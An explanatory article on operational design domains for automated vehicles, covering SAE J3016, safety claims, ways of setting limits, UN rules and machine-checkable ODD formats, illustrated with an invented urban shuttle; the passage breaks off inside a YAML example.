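# Operational design domains: stating where an automated system may operate

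## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions an automated system is designed to work in. These can include places, roads, weather, light, time of day, traffic and speed. The term comes from automated driving. A company may have evidence that its vehicle drives safely on dry, well-marked streets in one town but no evidence that it can handle a mountain pass in snow, so it states the conditions it built the vehicle for and limits its safety claims to them. Developers in aviation, shipping, farming and software have since adopted the idea.

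The makers of a hypothetical small urban shuttle designed it for mapped, lit town streets, at up to 40 km/h, in rain of at most 10 mm per hour and visibility of at least 150 m, with no snow, flooding or closed lanes. Together, these conditions are the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD). Each one is called an attribute and can be measured or classified.

### The definition in SAE J3016

The standard definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the field as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers that issues voluntary standards. J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the "operating conditions" in which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and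 the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

"Operating conditions" include limits on the vehicle's own behaviour, such as its speed, as well as its surroundings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only. The conditions can also include the data link. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), on vehicles that a human can drive from a distance, treats the connection as one component of the ODD. The list in the definition is open-ended, and J3016 doesn't supply a full catalogue of attributes, which is instead provided by a separate standard, ISO 34503.

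A "feature" is one function of a system at one level of automation, such as automated parking or driving in motorway traffic jams. A car with both features has an ODD for each. Each feature has exactly one ODD, which can include many attributes, and all of them must hold at the same time. The shuttle at 30 km/h in light rain on a mapped, lit street is outside its ODD if a lane is closed, even though it meets every other condition.

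The phrase "specifically designed" refers to the manufacturer's intention. The manufacturer sets the ODD, usually based on what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that revenue potential and risk management may also influence it. A limit therefore does not prove that the vehicle would drive badly beyond it.

The definition also says "function", not "function safely". J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of performance. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) reports that the OpenODD standard from ASAM, a body that standardises automotive software formats, uses stronger wording, in which the system is designed to operate "safely and reliably" under the stated conditions. Anyone judging an ODD needs to know which of these meanings its makers intend.

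Under J3016, a brief lapse in a required condition does not necessarily count as an ODD exit, because the automated system determines when a change in conditions calls for a response. In one example, a motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they have faded, and it continues using its digital map or the vehicle ahead until the lines reappear. On a stricter reading, an exit happens as soon as any condition stops holding. The looser reading allows for worn paint, but it leaves the system to judge whether it is still within its own limits. A drafter can avoid the dispute by writing the tolerance into the ODD, for instance by allowing gaps in the lane lines up to a stated length.

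This wording is still current in December 2026. SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and April 2021. The first edition used the term "driving mode", which SAE later dropped as imprecise and too narrow. SAE International's *SAE Update on Global Ground Vehicle Standards* (2019) described the last of these revisions, made jointly with the standards organisation ISO, as meant specifically to deepen the ODD definition. Another revision is under way. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a successor to the joint text as a committee draft and gives August 2023 as the start of work. No new edition has been published yet, and engineers still cite the 2021 text, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) did in November.

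### Why most levels of automation have a limited domain

J3016 defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. The levels are based on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time, including steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to it and planning manoeuvres. It excludes choosing a destination or a departure time. The levels differ in who performs the task, who provides the fallback (the response when the system can no longer continue) and whether the ODD has limits.

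| Level | Driving task | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System steers and controls speed; human watches the road and supervises | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | Human, after a request to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE uses "automated driving system" (ADS) for systems at Level 3, 4 or 5. At Level 2, the driver decides whether the conditions suit the system. Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor and enforce their own limits, and must not engage outside them. When a Level 3 system is about to leave its ODD, it prompts a human to take over, with enough time to respond. At Level 4, the user may be asleep, so the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, without help.

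SAE defines Level 5 as having an unlimited ODD, meaning that the system can drive wherever, and in whatever road conditions, a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. A Level 4 system would become Level 5 if its makers removed its last design limit. Because the standard is a human driver, a Level 5 vehicle may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road. It may also stay within the United States for legal or business reasons and still count as Level 5.

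A system's level and its ODD are separate facts, and a buyer learns little from one without the other. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out traffic and the route never changes. SAE International considers a Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather much harder to build than such a shuttle.

### Four domains that are easy to confuse

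Three related terms describe conditions regardless of what anyone designed the system for.

The operational domain is all the conditions that can occur where a system operates. For the shuttle, that means any street or weather conditions that can occur in the town, including cloudbursts, snow and burst water mains. FAME's *Operational domain (OD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, also allows the term to cover artificial test conditions.

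The target operational domain is specific to one deployment. Suppose a council wants the shuttle to run between the station and the hospital all year round. The target operational domain then includes several days of snow and a Saturday market that closes a lane. BSI (2023), the British standards body, notes that a target operational domain may contain conditions outside the ODD. The council has to deal with these conditions before the first trip, by suspending service on some days, changing the route or asking the makers to extend the design.

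The current operational domain is the "real-time real-world conditions" that the system is experiencing (BSI, *Current operational domain*, 2023). For example, an automated vehicle might be travelling at 32 km/h on a mapped, lit street, in rain of 4 mm per hour, with visibility of 600 m and no snow, flooding or closed lane.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) expresses these relations mathematically. For attributes A₁ to Aₙ, a state of the surroundings is a tuple containing one value for each attribute, and the operational domain is a set of such tuples. The current operational domain is the single tuple that holds at the vehicle's coordinates at the present time. The ODD can likewise be written as the set of tuples that the makers designed for. The shuttle is inside its ODD if the current tuple belongs to this set, and the council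 can run its service without interruption if the whole target operational domain lies within it.

Professional glossaries mix the terms up too. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) lists both "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms of the ODD, although FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024) explains how a target operational domain differs from an ODD. If the council made the same mistake and copied its target operational domain into a permit application under the heading "ODD", it would be stating that the makers had designed the shuttle for snow.

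### The safety claim is conditional

An ODD by itself is only a description. A safety claim adds a promise about risk, and the promise has the form of an "if … then" statement:

*For all conditions c: if c lies in the ODD, then the risk under c stays below r.*

Here r is a stated threshold, such as a number of injury crashes per million kilometres. J3016 contains no such number, so somebody has to choose one and defend it. They usually do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO (2023) lists organisations that develop safety cases among the intended users of its ODD standard.

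The words "for all conditions" make the claim demanding. A maker could instead promise that the average risk across the ODD stays below r, which can be a much weaker claim. Suppose the shuttle spends 99% of its hours in dry weather at a risk of 1 unit per hour, and 1% in the heaviest rain its ODD permits, at a risk of 30. The average risk is 1.29, well below a threshold of 2, but passengers in heavy rain face fifteen times that threshold.

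The makers' claim covers only conditions inside the ODD. In rain of 12 mm per hour, which is outside it, the shuttle might drive perfectly or hit a parked car, and the claim would be true either way. A vehicle may be able to handle some conditions outside its ODD.

A narrower ODD makes the claim easier to support. If the claim holds for a set of conditions, it holds for every part of that set, so removing conditions can never make it false. The average version lacks this property, since removing the dry hours from the example above raises the average from 1.29 to 30. If the shuttle's makers lower its rain limit from 10 mm per hour to 1, they no longer need any evidence about heavy rain, but the service must stop whenever rain exceeds 1 mm per hour. A vehicle with an empty ODD satisfies any safety claim but can never operate. A strong safety claim therefore means little until the reader knows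 how much of the intended service the ODD covers.

The safety claim can also be true and still fail to protect people if the vehicle leaves its ODD and no one notices. Suppose the risk is 1 unit per hour inside the ODD and 50 outside it, and the shuttle spends 1% of its hours outside undetected. The overall risk is then 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49 units per hour. About a third of the expected harm comes from the 1% of driving that the safety claim does not cover. Evidence about behaviour inside the ODD therefore has to come with evidence that the system, or someone responsible for it, will recognise the boundary.

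### Failing inside the domain and operating outside it

SAE International distinguishes between two events that call for a fallback, an ODD exit and a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle that stops the system from driving reliably. A radar that breaks on a clear day, for example, is a system failure within the ODD. A vehicle using a feature built for traffic jams exits the ODD when the jam clears, even if every part is working.

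A crash can also happen inside the ODD when no part has failed. For example, the shuttle might misjudge a cyclist's path in light rain on a mapped street, with all its sensors working. This counts directly against the safety claim, since the makers promised low risk in these conditions. A crash after a camera fails on a dry afternoon also counts against it, because the risk inside the ODD includes the risk of parts breaking. A crash in rain of 20 mm per hour doesn't, because that rain is outside the ODD, but it raises the questions of why the shuttle was still moving and whether it could detect the rain.

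Whether a situation falls inside an ODD depends on what the makers wrote down. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced road works inside its ODD, and a remote human sends it a new path around them. The shuttle's ODD excludes closed lanes, so the same road works could put it outside its ODD. Vague wording leaves room for argument after a crash. Some of SAE's examples specify "fair weather", which is good enough to illustrate a definition, but a manufacturer that used the phrase in its ODD could claim that drizzle was never included. A limit of 10 mm of rain per hour would be harder to dispute, because it could be checked against a nearby rain gauge.

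### From road vehicles to other systems

The US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels of J3016 in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 2016. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. In 2017, the US road safety agency issued guidance called Automated Driving Systems 2.0, which encouraged developers to define and document an ODD for each system.

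Other industries have adapted the idea. Rødseth and colleagues proposed an "operational envelope" for ships, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* discusses alongside the road standards. In aviation, a 2024 conference paper connected the ODD to runtime monitoring of AI-based aircraft systems. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a study of vision-language models, cites that paper. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* offers a framework for farming.

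*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) extends the idea to systems that do not travel, namely software agents that revise the systems they run. Humans fix a purpose, an objective and some rules that must always hold. The agent may revise anything within those bounds but nothing outside them. The paper overstates the similarity when it calls the correspondence with the ODD exact. The shuttle's ODD describes the circumstances in which its makers expect it to work, whereas the agent's bounds describe what it is allowed to change. An agent could stay within all of its bounds and still meet a situation its designers never prepared it for.

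## Choosing the conditions and setting their limits

An ODD usually starts from a planned service. A council that wants a shuttle between the station and the hospital, for instance, will have a route and a timetable in mind before it considers limits on rainfall. The drafters describe the service, survey the target operational domain and list the attributes that could affect the driving. They then ask how each attribute, alone or combined with others, could lead to harm, and set limits that they can show the vehicle meets. Finally, someone outside the team reviews the result. Drafters usually have to repeat these steps. If a limit would cancel a quarter of the timetable, for example, they reconsider the vehicle's design or the route.

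### Starting from a mapped route

For fleets of Level 4 vehicles, AVSC (2020), an industry consortium under SAE, recommends starting from particular streets on a map. It advises against starting from a class of road, such as "minor arterials", because people apply the classes subjectively and inconsistently, and because a class name leaves out most of what makes one road harder to drive than another.

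Surveyors can walk and measure a mapped route, recording its blind turns, roundabouts, tunnels and school zones, the dips that flood and the places where the mobile signal drops. They can also calculate the angle of the sun on each street at each hour. The developers then test the vehicle on the route to find what it must avoid, and write down the conditions it can and cannot handle. On the council's route, surveyors would find the Saturday market and an underpass that floods. A single year's survey might miss the worst weather, so the drafters would also need the town's rainfall records.

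AVSC also argues that no third party can discover a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, because the limits depend partly on the makers' technology and business plans. A reviewer can find gaps and vague wording, but has to ask the makers for the limits and the reasons for them.

### Three groups of attributes

Drafters don't have to invent the list of attributes. In 2020 BSI published PAS 1883, a taxonomy that sorts them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023 with the same three groups. The draft that preceded it, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), explains what belongs in each:

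- Scenery is everything with a fixed location, including roads, junctions, signs and temporary road layouts. A lifting bridge counts as scenery even though it opens and closes, because it stays in the same place.
- Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and, less obviously, data connections.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move, which include other road users and the vehicle itself. A limit on the vehicle's own speed therefore goes here.

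The draft gives all three groups equal importance. Drafters may add attributes if they put each one in the right place and state how to measure it objectively. They may also write limits that depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

AVSC's document defines everyday words with numbers, for use with such a taxonomy. Rain is light below about 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6 mm and heavy above that. Fog has five grades. The words help passengers, but they are too broad to serve as limits. The shuttle's maximum of 10 mm per hour falls inside "heavy rain", which has no upper end, and its minimum visibility of 150 m falls in the middle of the second-worst grade of fog. If its makers published only the labels, they would have to promise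 either more or less than they had designed for.

The two documents also differ over the purpose of a rain limit. AVSC uses "moderate rain" to indicate how much the rain obscures the sensors, and does not assume that the vehicle measures rainfall. ISO requires the vehicle to know the near real-time values of its ODD attributes so that it can compare them with the limits. AVSC's reading suits a public description, since passengers mainly want to know whether the shuttle will come. ISO's is better for a safety claim because it gives a crash investigator a figure to check. Its drawback is that two showers with the same rainfall may obscure a camera to different degrees, so the makers have to allow for the worse one.

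### What a list of attributes leaves out

Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik, two safety engineers, argued in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) that simple lists of obvious conditions, such as road type, weather and time of day, omit much of what matters. Their own list adds the camber and banking of the road, glare, electromagnetic interference, lanes that change direction at certain hours, the age of the map, and temporary traffic rules such as those for a hurricane evacuation. A vehicle that moves between regions may meet blue stop signs or traffic lights mounted sideways. Koopman and Fratrik also want developers to decide explicitly whether to include rare events such as police traffic stops, which a drafter can easily overlook.

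Part of this fits into ISO's three groups, but behaviour is harder to place. Koopman and Fratrik include traffic laws, social norms and the signals drivers use to negotiate with each other, whereas ISO assigns the behaviour of other road users to test scenarios. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal by WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, for the guidance to new UN rules, also starts from the position that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

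Leaving people's behaviour out of an ODD makes the ODD easier to check, but the system's safety still depends on that behaviour. Suppose drivers near the station habitually flash their headlights to let others pull out. The shuttle could stay within every limit in its ODD and still misread the signal, while an identical shuttle with the same ODD would be safer in a town without the custom. Makers who follow ISO therefore also need a list of assumptions about how people behave, and their safety case has to rely on both the ODD and that list.

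Drafters also often omit combinations of conditions. Low sun and a wet road may each be harmless alone, but together they produce glare that hides a cyclist. The hazard analysis has to cover such pairs, because a drafter who assesses each attribute separately will allow both.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Every list is incomplete, so an ODD needs a rule for conditions that its drafters did not think of. A restrictive definition permits only what it lists. A permissive definition permits everything that it does not exclude. (AVSC uses "permissive" differently, for any single condition that a vehicle can handle.)

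Suppose a burning skip fills one of the shuttle's streets with thin smoke. Visibility is still 200 m, and smoke isn't listed in the ODD. Under a permissive definition, the shuttle is inside its ODD, so the makers have promised low risk in smoke without ever having considered it. Under a restrictive definition, it is outside, and the promise doesn't apply. Either way, the shuttle may keep driving because it cannot recognise smoke. The choice of definition determines who is responsible for the unforeseen condition, but protecting the passengers from it also requires a runtime monitor that can detect it.

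Nobody can literally apply a restrictive definition, which excludes everything it does not list, even though it seems safest. Drafters do not list every object a shuttle might meet, such as pigeons or wheelie bins, and a shuttle that had to stop for each unlisted object could not run a service. Drafters therefore list broad classes, which also admit cases they did not foresee. Under a rule in ISO's draft, naming a general attribute includes all of its predefined subdivisions. An ODD that permits "rainfall" without a number therefore permits a cloudburst, so the ODD for a vehicle that can handle only light rain needs to specify light rain.

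Makers who use a permissive definition must foresee every dangerous condition. If they use a restrictive one, they must instead foresee every harmless condition, because the vehicle will stop needlessly in any they leave out. A needless stop is usually less serious than a missed danger, although a vehicle that stops in a live lane creates a hazard of its own. A sensible compromise is to be restrictive about weather and road surfaces, where the possibilities are few enough to name, and to list broad classes for what people and animals do in a street.

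### Deriving a limit from risk

Once rainfall is on the list, someone has to set its limit. One way is to decide how much risk is acceptable and find the rainfall at which the vehicle exceeds that risk. Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed a method of this general kind in *Identifying the Operational Design Domain for an Automated Driving System through Assessed Risk*.

Suppose the shuttle's makers accept at most 2 injury crashes per million kilometres under any condition they permit. They estimate the crash rate at several rainfall rates, using simulations they have checked against track tests. The figures below are invented.

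| Rainfall (mm per hour) | Best estimate (injury crashes per million km) | Upper end of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

The best estimate stays below 2 even at 15 mm per hour, but the upper end of the range does not, because the makers have less evidence about heavier rain. A careful drafter uses the upper end, so the limit is 10 mm per hour. Because this limit depends on the makers' evidence, they could raise it by collecting more, without changing the shuttle. They could also permit heavier rain at a lower speed.

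Road driving alone could not supply this evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the injury crash rate is below 2 per million kilometres, a fleet has to drive about 1.5 million kilometres without an injury crash. If the town has 30 service hours a year with rain of 5 to 10 mm, and the shuttle averages 20 km/h, one shuttle covers 600 km a year in such rain, so the makers would need 2,500 shuttle-years. Almost any risk-derived weather limit therefore depends on simulation, and a reviewer should ask how the makers checked the simulated rain before asking about the crash rate.

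The vehicle must also be able to stay within each limit. Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2020), in a paper on defining an ODD so that it supports the safety case, describe four ways to keep a vehicle inside its ODD. The makers can build the restriction into the feature, as with the shuttle's top speed. They can have the system check a trip before accepting it, which works for unmapped streets. They can use statistics about places and times, for instance by excluding the market street on Saturdays. Or the vehicle can measure the condition as it drives, as it must with rain. If none of these methods can enforce a limit, the drafter should reword the limit or redesign the shuttle.

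### Deriving limits from recorded data

For some systems nobody knows the limits well enough to write them down, but years of operating records exist. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a way to construct an ODD from such records. Each record is a point x whose coordinates are the values of the attributes, and each point labelled as inside the ODD becomes an anchor. The method gives any new condition an affinity to each anchor xᵢ, between 0 and 1:

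αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls along each attribute, and the method calculates it from the spacing of the anchors, so that isolated records have little influence. The method then combines the affinities:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

A condition with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors, and none to any others, scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers calibrate this threshold on held-back records, according to the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also have records of conditions known to lie outside the ODD, the method reduces the influence of nearby anchors until those conditions score below a set maximum.

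The obvious alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record. However, it fills in gaps that may exist for good reason. In a test on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the ODD and checked points from it. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of them. The new method wrongly included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from the excluded region.

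It was much worse at recovering the whole domain. On two aviation datasets whose true ODD was known, more than 99% of the conditions it admitted were correct. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid conditions, it excluded about 41% of the valid test points in one dataset and 54% in the other. The 10% target depends on future conditions resembling the recorded ones, and the records did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

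A more basic limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the method finds conditions with dense data, and these are not necessarily safe. If the shuttle had driven through 14 mm of rain several times and avoided accidents only by luck, the method would include 14 mm in the ODD. It might also exclude quiet foggy nights merely because the shuttle seldom ran in them. These records can help outline an ODD, especially by showing which conditions occur together, but the rainfall limit still needs a justification based on risk. Christensen and colleagues present their method as support for experts drafting an ODD.

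### The example shuttle's ODD

The following table defines the invented shuttle's ODD. Its figures and reasons are invented too.

| Attribute | Limit | ISO group | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | Mapped town streets only | Scenery | The shuttle finds its position by comparing sensor readings with a stored map |
| Lighting | Daylight or working street lamps | Environmental | Its cameras miss people in dark clothing on unlit streets |
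| Speed | At most 40 km/h | Dynamic | The shortest sight line on the route is 25 m; on a wet road the shuttle stops within 21 m from 40 km/h but needs 31 m from 50 |
| Rain | At most 10 mm per hour | Environmental | Above this, the makers cannot show a crash rate below their threshold |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Environmental | The shuttle needs 8 seconds to check and clear a junction, in which a car at 60 km/h covers 133 m |
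| Snow | None falling or lying | Environmental and scenery | Snow hides kerbs and markings, and the makers have not tested in it |
| Flooding | None | Scenery | The sensors cannot measure the depth of water |
| Closed lanes | None | Scenery | The temporary layout contradicts the map |

The stopping distances are based on a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². From 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the shuttle travels 5.6 m before it brakes and 15.4 m while braking.

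The table needs a rule for conditions it does not list. For precipitation and road surfaces, anything unlisted is outside the ODD. The makers permit only liquid rain and only dry or wet roads, so hail, black ice and freezing rain are excluded. Without this rule, freezing rain could count as rain of less than 10 mm per hour. For road users, any person, vehicle or animal that ordinarily appears on the mapped streets is inside the ODD, even if unlisted. The makers set no limit on wind or temperature, so their safety claim has to hold at any wind speed or temperature.

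### What UN rules ask manufacturers to describe

Two new UN instruments will make a description like this a legal matter in many countries. UN Regulation No. 185 covers countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that indexes vehicle regulations, records the vote on Regulation No. 185 at a session of 22 to 26 June 2026.

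The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object by then. Each country decides how much of the global regulation to write into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft of the global regulation, a manufacturer's description of the ODD must cover geographic limits, the type and condition of roads and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. The shuttle's table would need at least one more row, since it leaves traffic to the reading rule. The description feeds into the safety case, and another proposal from WMG says the guidance should make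 clear that manufacturers must consider dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. The description would then need to state which speed goes with which rainfall, rather than only that speed depends on rain.

Neither instrument sets a maximum rainfall or any similar figure. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that both rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The manufacturer chooses the limits and justifies them to an authority, which assesses the justification. Two authorities could assess the same justification differently. The drafters evidently see the ODD provisions as unfinished, since GlobalAutoRegs lists "ODD description" among the topics for a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029.

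The older UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, sets some of the ODD's limits itself. It allows such features only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German authorities approved under this regulation in 2021, has a narrower ODD than the regulation permits. The version approved in late 2024 works on German motorways at up to 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle.

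Drive Pilot may travel more than twice as fast as the shuttle because its ODD excludes most of what makes a town street difficult. It also requires a vehicle ahead, whereas most of the shuttle's limits concern things that must be absent. Such a narrow ODD also makes the feature less valuable to buyers. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, with weak demand and high costs among the reasons.

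## Writing the domain so that software can check it

A council officer can read the shuttle's table and decide whether a wet afternoon falls within its limits. Software has to make the same decision when it selects test cases, plans a route or monitors a moving vehicle, so it needs each limit written as a formula that is either true or false. Writing the formulas also reveals questions that the table leaves open, such as what should happen when a sensor supplies no value.

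### The domain as a set of points

Every combination of attribute values, including the current one, is a point in the product space D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, where each D is the set of values that one attribute can take. The ODD is a subset of this space. It usually has infinitely many points, since rain can take any value between 0 and 10 mm per hour. Drafters therefore write a specification, which is a finite formula, and the ODD consists of the points that make it true:

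ODD = {x ∈ D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ : Spec(x) is true}

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* builds a specification from statements that compare one attribute with one value, such as "rain ≤ 10". The drafter can negate these statements with "not" and join them with "and". The paper leaves conditional limits to later work, but "not" and "and" are enough to express them, because "if A, then B" means the same as "not (A and not B)". Limits that depend on time are harder to express. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle tolerates two minutes of heavy rain, so its limit depends on past conditions, but a point records the attribute values at only a single moment. One remedy is to add an attribute for the number of minutes the heavy rain has lasted.

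The simplest specification gives each attribute its own range, regardless of the others. The allowed region is then a box, as in the shuttle's table. Suppose tests show that the shuttle's cameras detect pedestrians later in heavier rain, so its makers lower the speed limit to 30 km/h when rain exceeds 5 mm per hour. On a chart of speed against rain, the original box covers speeds up to 40 km/h and rain up to 10 mm per hour. The new rule removes the corner where speed exceeds 30 km/h and rain exceeds 5 mm per hour, leaving an L-shaped region. No single box matches this region, because a box large enough to contain it also includes the forbidden corner, and the largest box inside it excludes 40 km/h even on dry days. The drafter needs two overlapping boxes, one for speeds up to 40 km/h with rain up to 5 mm per hour, and one for speeds up to 30 km/h with rain up to 10 mm per hour.

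The 2021 concept paper for OpenODD, from the standards body ASAM, combines a motorway ODD that permits 130 km/h in sunshine with a town ODD that permits 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. A single box around both would permit 130 km/h on a town street in the rain. The combined ODD avoids this by keeping each speed and weather limit attached to its type of road.

Some limits are easier to write as exclusions, which remove a set of points from a larger one. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport and cities, gives the example of a vehicle that cannot turn right at roundabouts. It also shows how software can misapply such a rule. Suppose a test scenario is labelled "right turn" and "roundabout" because the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout. A search that excludes scenarios with both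 labels will discard this one, although it belongs in the ODD and the developers may need the test. The software has to apply the rule to each moment of the journey separately.

A limit can also tighten gradually. The shuttle's makers could replace their 30 km/h rule with the inequality v + 2r ≤ 50, where v is speed in km/h and r is rain in mm per hour. The top speed would then fall steadily from 40 km/h at 5 mm of rain to 30 km/h at 10 mm. A bounded region whose edges all come from linear inequalities like this one is a convex polytope. "Convex" means that the region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The L-shaped region is not convex, since it contains (40 km/h, 5 mm) and (30 km/h, 10 mm) but not their midpoint, (35 km/h, 7.5 mm).

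The choice of shape determines whether some conditions are allowed. At 35 km/h in 7 mm of rain, the shuttle would meet the sloping limit, because 35 + 14 = 49, but it would break the 30 km/h rule. The makers should use the sloping limit only if they have tested the speeds and rainfall along the slope. They have not, so they keep the simpler rule.

### Languages and file formats

ISO 34503 uses structured sentences that people can read, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* sets out their grammar in more detail and adds examples. Several groups have also built formats that software can process.

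In 2021, Patrick Irvine, Edward Schwalb and colleagues proposed a language with two levels. According to Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, one level is structured natural language for regulators and engineers, with statements that include conditions, exclude them or make one depend on another. *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021) added the formal level, which places every situation inside or outside the ODD. It accepts restrictive and permissive rules, imports existing vocabularies, and lets drafters state uncertainty and acceptable risk. The paper includes a worked example.

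OpenODD has more industrial support, with Volkswagen, Bosch and DENSO among its authors. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, free of charge, after a project that ASAM had started in August 2022. Its core is a data model that does not depend on any file format. The model contains taxonomies, which list the attributes and their possible values, and modules, which are reusable rules that include or exclude conditions. A drafter can write the same content in three forms:

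- YAML, a plain-text format in which indentation shows what belongs to what;
- a table, such as a spreadsheet;
- OpenSCENARIO DSL, the language in which test engineers describe driving scenarios.

Software can translate one form into another, so a council could review a spreadsheet while the shuttle's makers work with the equivalent YAML. OpenODD can also describe the target and current operational domains. If the council and the makers use the same taxonomy, a program can compare what the town needs with what the shuttle can do.

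OpenODD is only a format, so drafters need other software to write and check the files. Cognisarc's *OpenODD DSL Documentation* describes an editor that generates the YAML. Its tutorial, *Define an ODD Module*, shows how to choose attributes from an imported taxonomy, add values with units and combine the conditions with "and" or "or".

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files, to turn the ISO taxonomy into templates that restrict what a drafter can enter. In the paper's template, a lane's width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m, with 2.7 as the default. The direction of travel has no default, so the drafter has to choose left or right. Given a speed limit of 31 and a template maximum of 30, Pkl rejected the file and displayed the rule it had broken. Pkl can export a valid file to other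 common formats, including YAML.

These checks catch missing and mistyped entries, which helps a company that maintains ODDs for many vehicles. But they apply to the document, and the researchers did not test whether a vehicle's current conditions fall inside the ODD. They left comparing two ODDs to future work. Their exported example gives lane width as a single figure, 2.8 m, without marking it as a minimum or a maximum. ASAM notes that fixing an attribute at one value rarely makes sense in an ODD, which normally needs ranges.

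In *VeriODD*, Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025) automated the translation of a readable file into formal logic, which engineers had previously done by hand. Their tool takes an ODD and a set of current conditions, both in YAML, and converts them into input for Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 returns "SAT" (satisfiable) if it finds such values and "UNSAT" if it proves that none exist.

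The main demonstration was a parking assistant. Its ODD requires a space longer than 12 m on a curve, and excludes spaces that have a puddle or snow and also lie on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a snow-covered space of 13 m on the shoulder, Z3 returned UNSAT, meaning the space was outside the ODD. Rafie and colleagues also ran 145 tests that compared the tool's translations with the expected text. They checked up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They had not yet fully aligned the input with OpenODD's YAML.

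The published translation stores the surface as free text, so if a vehicle's software reported "snow" instead of "snow_covered", the text would match neither excluded surface and the same parking space would pass the check. A fixed list of permitted values, like the one Pkl enforces for the direction of travel, would catch the error.

### Checking the shuttle's current conditions

In the style of VeriODD's input, the shuttle's ODD looks like this:

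```
normal_limits:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    street: mapped
    lit: true
    speed: <= 40 km/h
    rain: <= 10 mm/h
    visibility: >= 150 m
    snow: false
    flooding: false
    closed_lane: false

too_fast_in_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rain: > 5 mm/h
    speed: > 30 km/h

shuttle_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - normal_limits
  EXCLUDE_OR:
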